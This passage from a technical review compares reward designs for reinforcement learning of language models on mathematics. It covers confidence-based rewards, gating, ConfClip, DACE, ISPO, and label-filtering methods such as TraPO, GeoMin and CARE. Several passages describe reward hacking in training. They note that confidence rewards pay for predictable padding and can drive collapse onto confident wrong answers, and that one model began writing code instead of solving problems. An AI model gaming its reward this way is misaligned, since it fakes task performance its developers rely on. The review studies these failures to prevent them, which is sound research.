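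That helped for a while. The combined run stayed above 65% on GSM8K until step 200, then fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. To prevent this, they added a safeguard called KL-Cov, from earlier work on entropy. It uses the relation described earlier, that entropy falls when updates favour tokens that were already likely. For each token $y_i$ in the batch, the method computes

$$\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \text{mean}\big)\times\big(A_i - \text{mean}\big)$$

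where each mean is over all the tokens in the batch. The product is large for likely tokens in high-advantage rollouts. KL-Cov picks the 2% of tokens with the largest products and penalises any change in their probabilities. The other 98% get the usual GRPO update. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

| Reward in training | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, end | MATH500, peak | MATH500, end |
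|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 74.9 | 73.2 | 59.0 | 56.0 |
| Self-certainty | 72.9 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 0.0 |
| Agreement | 75.0 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 1.4 |
| Both internal rewards | 73.2 | 1.1 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| Both, with KL-Cov | 73.0 | 64.9 | 55.0 | 50.6 |

The agreement run ended at step 280 and the others at step 340, after nearly six passes through the training problems. The peaks are almost the same for every internal reward, so the difference shows only in the longer runs. KL-Cov alone did not prevent collapse either. With self-certainty as the only reward, it raised GSM8K accuracy at step 160 from 22.4% to 46.2%, but accuracy still fell below 1% after step 200.

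Larger models did better. At 3 billion parameters, the combined run without KL-Cov still scored 80.4% on GSM8K at step 340, about the same as with it, but on MATH500 it scored only 47.4%, compared with 62.2% with KL-Cov. At 7 billion, the full method scored 91.5% on GSM8K at step 240, nearly level with the correctness run's 91.7%, while the run using self-certainty alone had fallen to zero.

It is less certain how KL-Cov works. Joarder and colleagues varied the strength of its penalty by a factor of 200 and accuracy barely changed, which they take as a sign of robustness. But at the lowest setting, 0.0005, the penalty is tiny compared with a typical advantage. The method also removes clipping for the selected tokens, which may account for some of the effect. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may also play a part. And 340 steps is well short of the roughly 1,000 steps at which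 He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed.

Joarder and colleagues never trained on correctness and self-certainty together, so their results apply only partly to that combination. The effect of scale still applies, because it depends only on how much each reward varies, but the gap would probably be smaller. Suppose seven rollouts split three, two, one and one over four answers, and the most common answer is right. The agreement reward then has a standard deviation of 0.12, and correctness has one of 0.49, about four times as large. If self-certainty varied 10 to 20 times as much as agreement in this group, it would vary roughly 2.5 to 5 times as much as correctness. But if all seven answers were wrong, correctness would produce no signal, though agreement still would. The equal weights used by Joarder and colleagues would also need to change, since with seven rollouts confidence needs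 about half the weight of correctness to guarantee that correct answers score above wrong ones.

The combined run's collapse should be less likely to recur if correctness replaces agreement. A model can raise agreement by converging on a wrong answer, but that earns no correctness reward, and the correctness run stayed stable to the end. However, if a model comes to rely on confident templates so heavily that no rollout gives the right answer, every correctness reward is 0 and provides no signal to correct this.

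KL-Cov at least seems compatible with a checker. When Joarder and colleagues added it to correctness training for 200 steps, accuracy on GSM8K ended at 75.7%, compared with 73.3% without it, and the difference on MATH500 could be due to chance. It also slowed learning during the first 20 steps, probably because it restrains the largest early updates.

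## Making the confidence reward depend on correctness

A plain weighted sum rewards extra confidence equally in right and wrong answers, and lowering the weight only makes that reward smaller. A designer can instead make the confidence reward depend on the checker's verdict. Researchers have tried rewarding confidence only in correct answers, penalising it in wrong ones, reversing the sign of the confidence reward on hard problems, and scoring right and wrong answers by different measures. The designs differ most in groups where every answer is wrong.

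### Rewarding confidence only in correct answers

The simplest version multiplies the confidence bonus by the correctness reward, which acts as a gate:

$$R = r\,(1 + \lambda u)$$

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however confident the model is. If $u$ is never negative, every correct answer gets at least 1, so no wrong answer can outrank a correct one at any $\lambda$. Log-probability and negative entropy are below zero, so a designer who uses them must shift the scores up first or keep $\lambda$ small.

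When every rollout is wrong, gating sets all the rewards to 0, so the group produces no update, as in ordinary GRPO. When every rollout is right, the rewards are $1 + \lambda u$ and $\lambda$ cancels, as it does in the plain sum, so confidence still drives full-size updates.

A large weight can also do harm in mixed groups. Suppose two of four answers are correct, one with $u = 1$ and the other with $u = 0$, and $\lambda$ is 3. The rewards are 4, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.25, so the less confident correct answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and becomes less likely. In general, a correct answer with $u = 0$ keeps a positive advantage only if

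$$\lambda\,\bar{u} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers in the group and $\bar{u}$ is their average confidence. The limit is 1 when half the answers are correct, but 0.14 when seven out of eight are. A weight that is harmless at first can therefore start to penalise hesitant correct answers as the model improves.

The best evidence for gating comes from a reward for length instead of confidence. As described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight on the length reward had little effect until it reached 0.25. They then gave that reward only to correct answers. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks for DeepSeek-R1-7B, which started at 68.0% accuracy with 54.2% of its answers over the limit:

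| Length reward | Weight | Accuracy, plain sum | Over limit, plain sum | Accuracy, GDPO | Over limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any answer | 1 | 68.3 | 0.9 | 68.8 | 0.2 |
| For any answer | 0.25 | 68.8 | 2.1 | 69.3 | 1.6 |
| For correct answers only | 1 | 68.3 | 10.7 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| For correct answers only | 0.25 | 70.6 | 20.2 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

With GDPO, gating the confidence reward at full weight raised accuracy more than cutting its ungated weight to a quarter. On AIME 2024, the gated run reached 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while all the ungated runs fell below the untrained model. With the plain sum, gating improved accuracy only when combined with a lower weight. Gating also made the weight usable for controlling the share of overlong answers, which now rose steadily as the weight fell instead of changing erratically.

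The gain could also have come from two sources other than better priorities. Answers were longer, which helps on hard problems. And once nearly all answers are short enough, the gated length reward is identical to the correctness reward, so GDPO counts correctness twice. A gated confidence reward would have the same useful side effect whenever the confidence scores were all similar, but raising the weight on correctness would be a simpler way to get it.

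Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, put an actual confidence measure behind the gate. Their Entropy Trend Reward, from April 2026, depends on whether the model becomes surer as it reasons, which is different from how sure it is on average. Wrong answers get −1 and correct ones get $1 + \lambda R_{\text{trend}}$. To compute the trend, the method splits the reasoning into steps at blank lines and measures the entropy $H_t$ at each step. Adding up the drops from step to step would give only the first entropy minus the last, so the method keeps a running total instead:

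$$S_t = 0.9\,S_{t-1} + (H_{t-1} - H_t), \qquad R_{\text{trend}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} S_t$$

with $S_1 = 0$. Take two answers of three steps whose entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.2. If the whole drop comes at the second step, $R_{\text{trend}}$ is 0.8 + 0.72 = 1.52. If it comes at the third, $R_{\text{trend}}$ is 0.8. Settling on an approach early earns nearly twice as much.

Xiong and colleagues argue that extra steps raise the reward only while they keep reducing uncertainty, but a step that leaves entropy unchanged still adds nine tenths of the previous running total to the reward. In the first answer above, a fourth step at entropy 0.2 raises the reward from 1.52 to 2.17, and an endless series of such steps would bring it close to 8. The formula therefore rewards predictable padding, the same weakness that ruined several runs trained on confidence alone. A correct answer can also score lower than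 a wrong one if it is long and entropy rises through it, pushing $\lambda R_{\text{trend}}$ below −2. A floor and a ceiling on $R_{\text{trend}}$ would fix both problems.

Neither problem appeared in the experiments, which lasted 207 updates. Across four benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's answers shrank from about 8,500 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy rose from 58.1% to 68.0%. Qwen3-8B's answers shrank from 8,900 tokens to 5,100, and its accuracy rose from 74.0% to 79.1%. Correctness training alone would have produced some of these gains. In the closest comparison, which kept the correctness reward but used only the overall drop in entropy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B averaged 63.4% and its answers stayed long. With the trend reward but no correctness reward, it averaged 49.2%, worse than before training, and its answers on MATH500 were only about 700 tokens long.

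Changing the factor from 0.9 to 0.8 cut the number of AIME 2024 problems solved from 17 to 8 out of 30. This is a surprisingly large effect for such a small change, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

Gating also throws away anything that confidence reveals about wrong answers. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, keep that information by adding an internal reward to every answer, right or wrong:

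$$R = r + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\text{ppl}(a \mid q)}{\text{ppl}(a)}\right)$$

Perplexity, written ppl, is $e$ raised to the negative average log-probability, so a low value means high confidence. The reward is high when the answer $a$ is much more predictable with the question $q$ than without it. The reward is low for stock phrases because they are predictable with or without the question.

Across 200 mathematics problems, with $\alpha$ at 1, partly correct solutions with a wrong final answer had an average advantage of −0.01, compared with −1.44 for completely wrong ones. A gate can't separate these two groups. But correct answers with no reasoning averaged −0.04, slightly below the partly correct solutions, so a weight of 1 is too high to keep correct answers ranked above wrong ones.

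In their main comparison of rewards, Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with $\alpha$ set to 0.2. The model averaged 69.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with correctness alone, 69.9% with average log-probability added, and 71.4% with their own reward added. With their reward alone, it averaged 21.0%, and its answers averaged 84 tokens. They left out the division by the standard deviation, so $\alpha$ did not cancel in groups where every answer was wrong. An ungated confidence reward can evidently help correctness training if its weight stays small in every group, although plain log-probability added less than one percentage point.

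### Penalising confident mistakes

ConfClip, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, introduced in September 2025, penalises confidence in wrong answers as well as rewarding it in right ones. A correct answer gets $+s$ and a wrong one gets $-s$, where

$$s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}$$

The confidence measure is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. The idea comes from how people learn. A student who answers correctly but hesitantly may have guessed, and a student who is confidently wrong has misunderstood something. The measure covers the whole response because a reasoning model has usually determined its answer well before writing it down, which makes the probability of the final answer alone a poor measure of confidence.

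Every correct answer now has a positive reward and every wrong one a negative reward, so the ordering condition always holds. The method still fails when all the answers are wrong. With confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, the rewards are −0.9, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.3. Their mean is −0.7 and their standard deviation is 0.235, so the least confident answer gets an advantage of +1.71. The update makes that answer much more likely, even though it is wrong. If this happens on enough hard problems, the model learns to give wrong answers with low confidence.

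Wrong answers can also receive most of the positive advantage in mixed groups. Suppose a group of eight has one correct answer with confidence 0.3, four wrong answers at 0.9 and three wrong answers at 0.1. The mean reward is −0.45. The correct answer's reward is 0.75 above the mean, while the rewards for the three low-confidence wrong answers are each 0.35 above it, or 1.05 in total.

The remedy is to clip the rewards. With a clipping width of 0.2, correct answers get between 0.8 and 1, and wrong answers get between −1 and −0.8. The table shows the advantages for the group of four, first with every answer wrong and then with the second answer correct:

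| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.8 (correct in the last two rows) | Confidence 0.8 | Confidence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, no clipping | −0.85 | −0.43 | −0.43 | 1.71 |
| All wrong, clipped | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| One correct, no clipping | −0.89 | 1.63 | −0.74 | 0.00 |
| One correct, clipped | −0.67 | 1.73 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

In the mixed group, clipping brings the advantages close to those of ordinary GRPO, which are 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. At this clipping width, no wrong answer can have a positive advantage in a mixed group of ten or fewer answers. ConfClip's 3-billion-parameter run used seven rollouts per problem, but its 7-billion-parameter run used fourteen, so a wrong answer could have a positive advantage there in rare cases.

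Zhang and colleagues say that clipping prevents excessively large updates towards wrong answers, but in the all-wrong group the update is no smaller than before, because dividing by the standard deviation restores its size. Clipping does change the update's direction, so that it pushes down the most confident answer and treats the other three alike. More importantly, once every wrong answer has a confidence of 0.8 or less, they all get a reward of −0.8 and the group produces no update. The model gains nothing by becoming less confident than that, which probably keeps training stable.

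The ablation fits this account. It used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. Without reward clipping, the run soon collapsed and produced only wrong answers, and the confidence of its final responses was several orders of magnitude lower than in the other runs. With clipping, confidence stayed close to that of ordinary GSPO.

The gains over correctness rewards alone were modest. Training followed the Intuitor recipe, with one pass through MATH. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 63.07% with GRPO to 64.34% with ConfClip on MATH, and from 78.39% to 79.23% on GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 71.49% to 72.36% on MATH and from 82.26% to 85.22% on GSM8K. Results on AIME 2024 were mixed. With 32 tries per problem, the smaller model solved six of the 30 problems at least once, up from four, but adding ConfClip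 to GSPO on the larger model reduced the number from seven to five.

Without repeated runs, it's hard to tell how much of a one-point gain is due to chance. One pass through MATH is also too short to show the slow collapse seen in longer runs with confidence rewards. ConfClip doesn't remove the risk of collapse, because it still favours the most confident answer when every answer is right.

### Reversing the sign on hard problems

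On a problem the model keeps getting wrong, its favourite approaches have already failed, so a less confident attempt may be more valuable. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Know When to Explore*, built a method on this idea called Difficulty-Aware Certainty-guided Exploration (DACE). It measures difficulty $d$ as the share of a problem's rollouts that are wrong, and uses it to choose the sign of the confidence reward:

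$$R = \begin{cases} r + 0.05\,c & \text{if } d < 0.4 \\ r - 0.05\,c & \text{if } d > 0.4 \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the average log-probability, rescaled within each group so that the least certain rollout gets 0 and the most certain gets 1. The paper's formula has a minus sign in front of the log-probability, which would make $c$ measure uncertainty, but the text consistently treats it as certainty.

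Li and colleagues motivate the rule with a toy experiment. A program picks a number from a normal distribution and learns the distribution's mean and its standard deviation $\sigma$. The reward depends on how close the number is to one of two peaks, and the task gets harder as one peak gets narrower. An extra term, $\alpha \ln \sigma$, rewards a wide distribution if $\alpha$ is positive and a narrow one if it is negative. Some of the final rewards:

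| Width of the peak | $\alpha = -0.1$ (rewards certainty) | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.05$ (rewards uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.078 | 0.097 |
| 1.0 | 0.289 | 0.233 | 0.218 |
| 1.2 | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.755 |

The best sign for the confidence reward switches as the task gets easier. On the hard tasks, rewarding uncertainty beat the alternatives, but it still earned very little and did not come close to solving them. A single number is also a poor model of a mathematical argument, where most low-probability text is nonsense.

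The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with sixteen rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 17.5% with DACE and 14.6% with GRPO. On AIME 2025, it was 17.2% with DACE and 15.9% with GRPO. The two methods were almost equal on easier problems, where DACE's accuracy differed by +0.5 points on AMC 2023 and −0.2 on MATH500. The paper emphasises that DACE's lead on AIME 2025 grew from 1.2 points with 16 tries per problem to 3.3 points with 128, but 3.3 points is only one of the 30 problems in that set.

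They also varied the threshold:

| Threshold | AIME 2024 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no confidence reward | 14.6 | 45.9 |
| 0 | 14.1 | 45.4 |
| 0.2 | 13.7 | 45.3 |
| 0.4 (default) | 17.5 | 46.9 |
| 0.6 | 15.4 | 46.3 |
| 0.8 | 20.7 | 47.6 |
| 1.0 | 15.6 | 46.7 |

According to the paper, a threshold of 0 means always rewarding certainty and a threshold of 1 means always penalising it. The rule above implies the opposite, since with a threshold of 0 every problem with a wrong answer would count as hard. Most likely, the experiments compared the threshold with the success rate, so that "hard" meant fewer than 40% correct. But the code may have followed the printed formulas exactly, including the minus sign. It would then match the paper's description at thresholds of 0 and 1, but would reward certainty on hard problems and penalise it on easy ones. The threshold results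 can't rule this out.

The evidence for switching the sign of the confidence reward is weak under either reading. Always penalising certainty averaged 46.7%, only 0.2 points below DACE's default, although it made answers three times as long. Most of DACE's small gain over GRPO may therefore come from discouraging certainty in general. Always rewarding certainty averaged 45.4%, slightly below GRPO.

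The switch is also abrupt. If the model solves a problem half the time, a group of sixteen attempts will fall on the wrong side of the threshold about 23% of the time, giving the confidence reward the wrong sign. Changing the coefficient gradually through zero would reduce the effect of these errors.

DACE rescales certainty to a fixed range because the certainty reward was prone to reward hacking in early runs. Like ranking, rescaling can give tiny differences in certainty too much weight. The model also began writing Python code in its solutions instead of working out the answer, so the developers gave any solution containing executable code a reward of 0.

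### Separate terms for right and wrong answers

A single measure of confidence may not suit both right and wrong answers. In June 2026, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, proposed Intrinsic Signal Policy Optimization (ISPO), which scores the two differently. It responds to a side effect they observed in correctness training. At the tokens that mattered most, entropy fell faster in wrong answers than in right ones, until the model was surer of its choices when it was wrong. Their reward is

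$$R = r + 0.5\,(2r-1)\,D + 0.1\,K$$

$D$ measures how much the reasoning raises the final answer's average log-probability per token. If that average is −0.1 with the reasoning and −0.5 without it, $D$ is 0.4. The factor $2r - 1$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so reasoning that strongly supports the answer earns a bonus only if the answer is right.

$K$ covers a small set of critical tokens. To qualify, a token has to be among the most uncertain tenth of its rollout, and training must have changed its log-probability by at least 0.3, a factor of about 1.35. In a correct answer, $K$ is the average log-probability of these tokens, so confidence pays. In a wrong answer, it is the average of

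$$H_t - \max(0,\ 0.3 - H_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy, so uncertainty pays, and entropy counts double below 0.3. A 90–10 split between two tokens contributes 0.33, and a 99–1 split contributes −0.19.

On its own, $K$ favours wrong answers, since log-probabilities are negative and entropy is usually well above zero. If the entropy at critical tokens is 1.6, roughly its value at the start of training, then with the weight of 0.1 and ignoring $D$, a typical correct answer scores 0.84 and a wrong one 0.16. At a weight of about 0.31, the two would tie.

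Chen and colleagues report by far the largest gains of any of these designs. With their method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 55.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% with GRPO. On AIME 2024, it averaged 48.9% over three training runs, compared with 28.9% with GRPO, and both standard deviations were little more than a point. Both terms seem to matter, since $D$ alone averaged 49.8% across the five benchmarks and $K$ alone averaged 47.6%. Using the same token reward for right and wrong answers lowered the average to 48.0%, which is the most direct evidence for treating them differently.

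Some of ISPO's gain on easier problems comes from a relatively weak baseline. With Qwen2.5-7B and sixteen samples per problem, ISPO scored 35.0% on AIME 2024 and 84.0% on MATH500, while its GRPO baseline scored 14.4% and 78.6%. But Li and colleagues' GRPO run on the same base model, with a somewhat different training set, reached 14.6% and 82.1%. Measured against that run, ISPO's AIME gain is almost unchanged, but its MATH500 gain is about two thirds smaller. All of ISPO's results come from Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems.

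### When every rollout is wrong

The checker can't rank the answers in an all-wrong group, so each design depends on its own assumption about which wrong answers are better. The same four wrong answers, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, show how far the assumptions diverge:

| Design | Advantage of the most confident answer | Advantage of the least confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.85 | −1.71 |
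| Confidence rewarded only if correct | 0 | 0 |
| ConfClip | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| DACE | −0.85 | 1.71 |

The plain sum strengthens the confident mistake, while DACE weakens it. DACE's weight of 0.05 also cancels out, which makes its advantages the same as those of ConfClip without clipping, the version that collapsed. Yet DACE remained stable even when it penalised certainty on every problem. One possible reason is that it sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, so its rollouts seldom had very low confidence.

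ISPO ranks answers by two quantities, so a single confidence score can't place it in the table. It generally favours wrong answers that depend less on their reasoning and are less certain at critical tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that a group of all-wrong answers almost always produces an update, but concede that it needn't point towards a correct answer. They describe the update as pressure to explore rather than a way of correcting errors. They also acknowledge that part of the variation in $D$ is noise, and that real differences shrink late in training as the rollouts become alike, so they keep the weight on $D$ small. The small weight works in mixed groups, but GRPO's rescaling cancels it in all-wrong groups.

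One experiment tested whether these updates are useful by taking problems on which every rollout was wrong at an early checkpoint and tracking how many the model solved later. ISPO solved more of them than GRPO, but by then the ISPO model was better at mathematics generally, so the extra solutions could have come from what it learned on other problems. Switching off $D$ and $K$ only in all-wrong groups would settle whether the updates helped, and the same test would work for ConfClip and DACE.

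Until this is tested, gating is the safest choice for groups where every answer is wrong, because it does no worse there than correctness training. If a designer wants some signal from these groups, there is a better reason to penalise confident mistakes than to reinforce hesitant ones. Penalising a confident mistake frees probability for other answers, including the right one, while giving a hesitant mistake a positive advantage makes a known error more likely. Setting the positive advantages in these groups to zero would keep only the penalty. The penalty's weight would have to be applied after normalisation, so that it doesn't cancel, and would have to be small, because the freed probability goes mostly to the answers that were already next most likely.

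## Dividing the rewards between problems or training stages

A designer can avoid weighing confidence against correctness by never giving both rewards to the same rollout. Labelled problems, which have a reference answer, can get the correctness reward, while unlabelled problems get an internal one. Alternatively, the run can start with one reward and switch to the other. Splitting by problem prevents a confident wrong answer from outranking a correct one on a labelled problem, but a misleading reward on unlabelled problems can still undo what the model learned from the labelled ones.

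### Adding unlabelled problems to labelled ones

Training on both kinds of problem together goes by the name of semi-supervised RLVR. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, tried the simplest version first. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems with answers and 3,000 without, using correctness for the first group and one of four internal rewards for the second. Their own method, TraPO, uses the vote but only on some of the unlabelled problems. Average scores in per cent:

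| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled problems only | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Plus 3,000 unlabelled, vote | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| Plus 3,000 unlabelled, self-certainty | 40.0 | 45.6 |
| Plus 3,000 unlabelled, token entropy | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Plus 3,000 unlabelled, sequence probability | 39.7 | 52.6 |
| Plus 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 labelled problems | 43.1 | 56.7 |

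Without a filter, the extra problems added at most 0.6 points in mathematics, and self-certainty lowered scores on the general benchmarks by 6.5 points. The problems themselves were useful, since labelling them would have added 3.7 points.

Semi-supervised training needs a way to identify which votes are reliable, because an unlabelled problem is as useful as a labelled one when the vote is right but harmful when the vote is wrong.

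### How TraPO filters the votes

TraPO looks at how the model's answers change during training. It works as follows:

1. For the first five to eight passes through the data, it updates the model only on labelled problems but samples rollouts for all of them.
2. After each pass, it records the share of correct rollouts for each labelled problem, and the share that agree with the vote for each unlabelled one.
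3. It averages the labelled problems' records into a reference curve.
4. It computes the cosine similarity between each unlabelled problem's curve and the reference.
5. It keeps the tenth of the unlabelled problems with the highest similarity, plus any others above a cut-off of about 0.5, and trains on them with the vote. Their curves then join the reference.

The idea makes most sense during the first step, when the model gets no reward on unlabelled problems. Any rise in agreement on those problems must then come from what the model learned on verified answers, which is some evidence that the answer it is converging on is right. This evidence gets weaker once a problem joins the training, because rewarding the majority answer raises agreement by itself.

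The published formula can hardly do this, though, because the cosine of two lists of positive numbers is rarely low. If the reference rises from 0.3 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a problem whose agreement falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over the same passes still has a similarity of 0.88. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore exclude almost nothing. Yet in the experiments, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 raised accuracy from 39.4% to 42.6%. The code probably does something the formula leaves out, such as subtracting each curve's average first.

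The filter seems to account for the gain, whatever its exact rule. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of picking 30% of the unlabelled problems. Random picks gave 39.7%, hardly better than the labelled problems alone. Picking the problems with the highest sequence probability gave 40.2%, the highest self-certainty 40.5%, and the best-matching curves 41.8%. So self-certainty was slightly useful for choosing which votes to trust. Three runs of full TraPO averaged 42.8%, with a spread of 0.4, so its lead over the unfiltered mixtures is unlikely to be due to chance. The supporting tables are less reliable. The mathematics scores for TraPO with only its top tenth of problems are identical to those for a random tenth, so one row is probably a copying error.

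The paper also offers a theorem. With high probability, it says, the error on unlabelled problems is at most

$$\text{error on labelled problems} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[1 - \text{similarity}] + L\,(1 - \bar{C} + \text{sampling error}) + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average share of rollouts that agree with the vote, and $\alpha$ and $L$ are constants. The proof assumes a very wide network in which correct answers to similar problems push the parameters in similar directions, and in which correct and wrong answers don't affect each other.

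Two steps in TraPO's proof don't hold up, so the case for the method rests on its experiments. The proof first shows that problems with similar gradients have similar curves, but then assumes the reverse, which doesn't follow. It also treats agreement with the vote as an estimate of the probability of the true answer, which is correct only if the vote is right. If a model has collapsed onto one wrong answer per problem, $\bar{C} = 1$ and the term that should indicate wrong votes disappears.

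The best-known result is that TraPO scored 45.6% with 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, while correctness training on 45,000 labelled problems scored 45.5%. Training on the 4,000 labelled problems alone gave 43.1%, so the unlabelled problems added 2.5 points. The 45,000-problem run was also a weak comparison. Its reported training time was only 2.3 times that of a run on 4,000 labelled problems, so each problem got about a fifth as much training. Yang and colleagues suggest that many passes over a small set can beat few passes over a large one.

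TraPO also depends on the model learning from the labelled problems. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled ones from other subjects raised its mathematics accuracy from 17.1% to 20.7%, compared with 19.5% for the vote without labels. Yang and colleagues recommend the method mainly for models that respond well to correctness training.

### GeoMin: comparing right and wrong rollouts inside the model

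In June 2026, much of the same group published a second filter in *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They found that 81.8% of the problems TraPO kept had a correct vote, but that TraPO kept only 12.3% of all the problems with one. They attribute this low share to the reference curve, which is an average and rises smoothly. The curve for a single problem goes up and down, so TraPO rejects many correct votes.

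GeoMin looks at the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. It takes the state at the last token of a rollout and scales it to length 1, so that only its direction matters. From the labelled problems, it estimates the average direction $\mu$ of correct rollouts and of wrong ones, and how tightly each group clusters around it, written $\kappa$. The model for each group is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve on the surface of a sphere:

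$$f(z) \propto e^{\kappa\,\mu^\top z}$$

where $z$ is a rollout's direction. A new rollout can then be closer to the correct group or to the wrong one.

The correct and wrong groups of rollouts hardly differ in an untrained model, so GeoMin spends its first 100 updates on labelled problems alone. It triples the advantages on any problem where a wrong rollout looks more correct than a right one, or the reverse, to push the groups apart. It adds unlabelled problems for the remaining 300 updates. Each gets a high score if the rollouts that agree with the vote resemble the correct group and those that disagree resemble the wrong group. GeoMin fits two overlapping bell curves to these scores and keeps the problems more likely to belong to the higher curve. It kept 88.5% of the correct votes, and 89.5% of the votes it kept were correct.

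Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult mathematics problems. Average scores in per cent:

| Training | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Vote, no labels | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| 10% labelled, vote on the rest | 43.2 | 67.8 |
| 10% labelled, TraPO | 43.8 | 67.2 |
| 10% labelled, GeoMin without the unlabelled stage | 46.2 | 67.0 |
| 10% labelled, GeoMin | 47.9 | 69.5 |
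| All labelled, correctness | 46.7 | 70.0 |

GeoMin beat full supervision in mathematics with a tenth of the labels. But the method in the fifth row, which uses no internal reward, scored only half a point below full supervision. The other 90% of the labels therefore added very little in this set-up, which makes full supervision easy to match. Of GeoMin's 4.1-point lead over TraPO, 2.4 points come from the labelled problems and their tripled advantages, and 1.7 from the filtered votes.

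The full-supervision run also lacked the tripled advantages. Two more runs would separate the causes, one using ordinary correctness training on the same 10% of labels and the other using GeoMin's reweighting with all of the labels.

Skipping the first stage lowered the score by 3.7 points, more than skipping the second did. A filter that learns from labelled rollouts doesn't help until correct and incorrect rollouts look different, and until then the model learns from bad votes. TraPO showed the same pattern, scoring 39.2% with two labelled-only passes and 42.6% with five.

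GeoMin's advantage over the unfiltered vote in mathematics held on two other models, while TraPO's held on only one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51.4% with GeoMin, 48.3% with TraPO and 47.6% with the unfiltered vote. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.3% with GeoMin, 39.1% with TraPO and 40.8% with the unfiltered vote. GeoMin's extra calculations took 5.7% of the training time. The method needs access to the hidden states of every layer, which some training systems don't expose.

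### RLAVR: choosing which problems to label

A perfect filter of this kind would keep only problems on which the model's top answer is already right. But a reference answer would often teach the model more on problems where its top answer is wrong, so Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, use their labels there. They call the task reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR). Their method requests labels during training, up to a set limit, instead of starting with a fixed labelled set.

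To measure what a label is worth, they compute a group's advantages twice, once with the true answer and once with the vote, and take the distance between the two lists:

$$d = \lVert A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{vote}} \rVert_2$$

They call it the corrective advantage gap. Take the earlier group of eight, in which three rollouts answer 42, two answer 40 and the other three each give a different number. The gap depends on which answer is right:

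| True answer | Gap |
|---|---|
| 42 | 0 |
| 40 | 4.8 |
| One of the three single answers | 4.5 |
| None of these | 2.8 |

A label is most useful when some rollouts are correct but the answer chosen by vote is wrong. If no rollout is correct, the label prevents a harmful update but doesn't provide a useful one, because every reward is then 0.

Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how well the vote's update can align with the correct one, and the bound falls as the gap grows. If the rollouts' gradients are equally large and unrelated, the cosine between the two updates is exactly $1 - d^2/2G$ for a group of $G$. For a true answer of 40, the cosine is −0.45, so the vote pushes the model partly in the opposite direction. But the bound loosens quickly when the gradients are less even. If the largest and smallest eigenvalues of their similarity matrix differ by a factor of 100, the bound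 for the same group is 0.95, which rules out almost nothing.

Calculating the gap requires the true answer, which isn't available until the label is bought. Their method, CARE, therefore trains two small networks to predict the gap from hidden states, answer lengths and the spread of answers. The first estimates the chance that the vote is right. Where this chance is highest, CARE uses the vote as the reward and multiplies the advantages by the chance. For the remaining problems, the second network predicts how many of the rollouts that disagree with the vote are correct. CARE then buys labels for the problems with the largest expected gap and drops the others. In a batch of 64 problems at the usual settings, about 13 get labels, 16 use votes and 35 are dropped.

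These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, with labels for 20% of each batch:

| Qwen3 base model | Vote only | Random labels, vote on the rest | Largest true gaps labelled, vote on the rest | CARE | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

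Labelling a random fifth of the problems and using the vote for the rest was no better than having no labels. Labelling the problems with the largest true gaps, which requires knowing all the answers, still performed well below CARE. When Wang and colleagues removed the vote and trained only on the labelled fifth, accuracy rose for every method of choosing labels, so the unfiltered votes had cancelled out the benefit of the labels.

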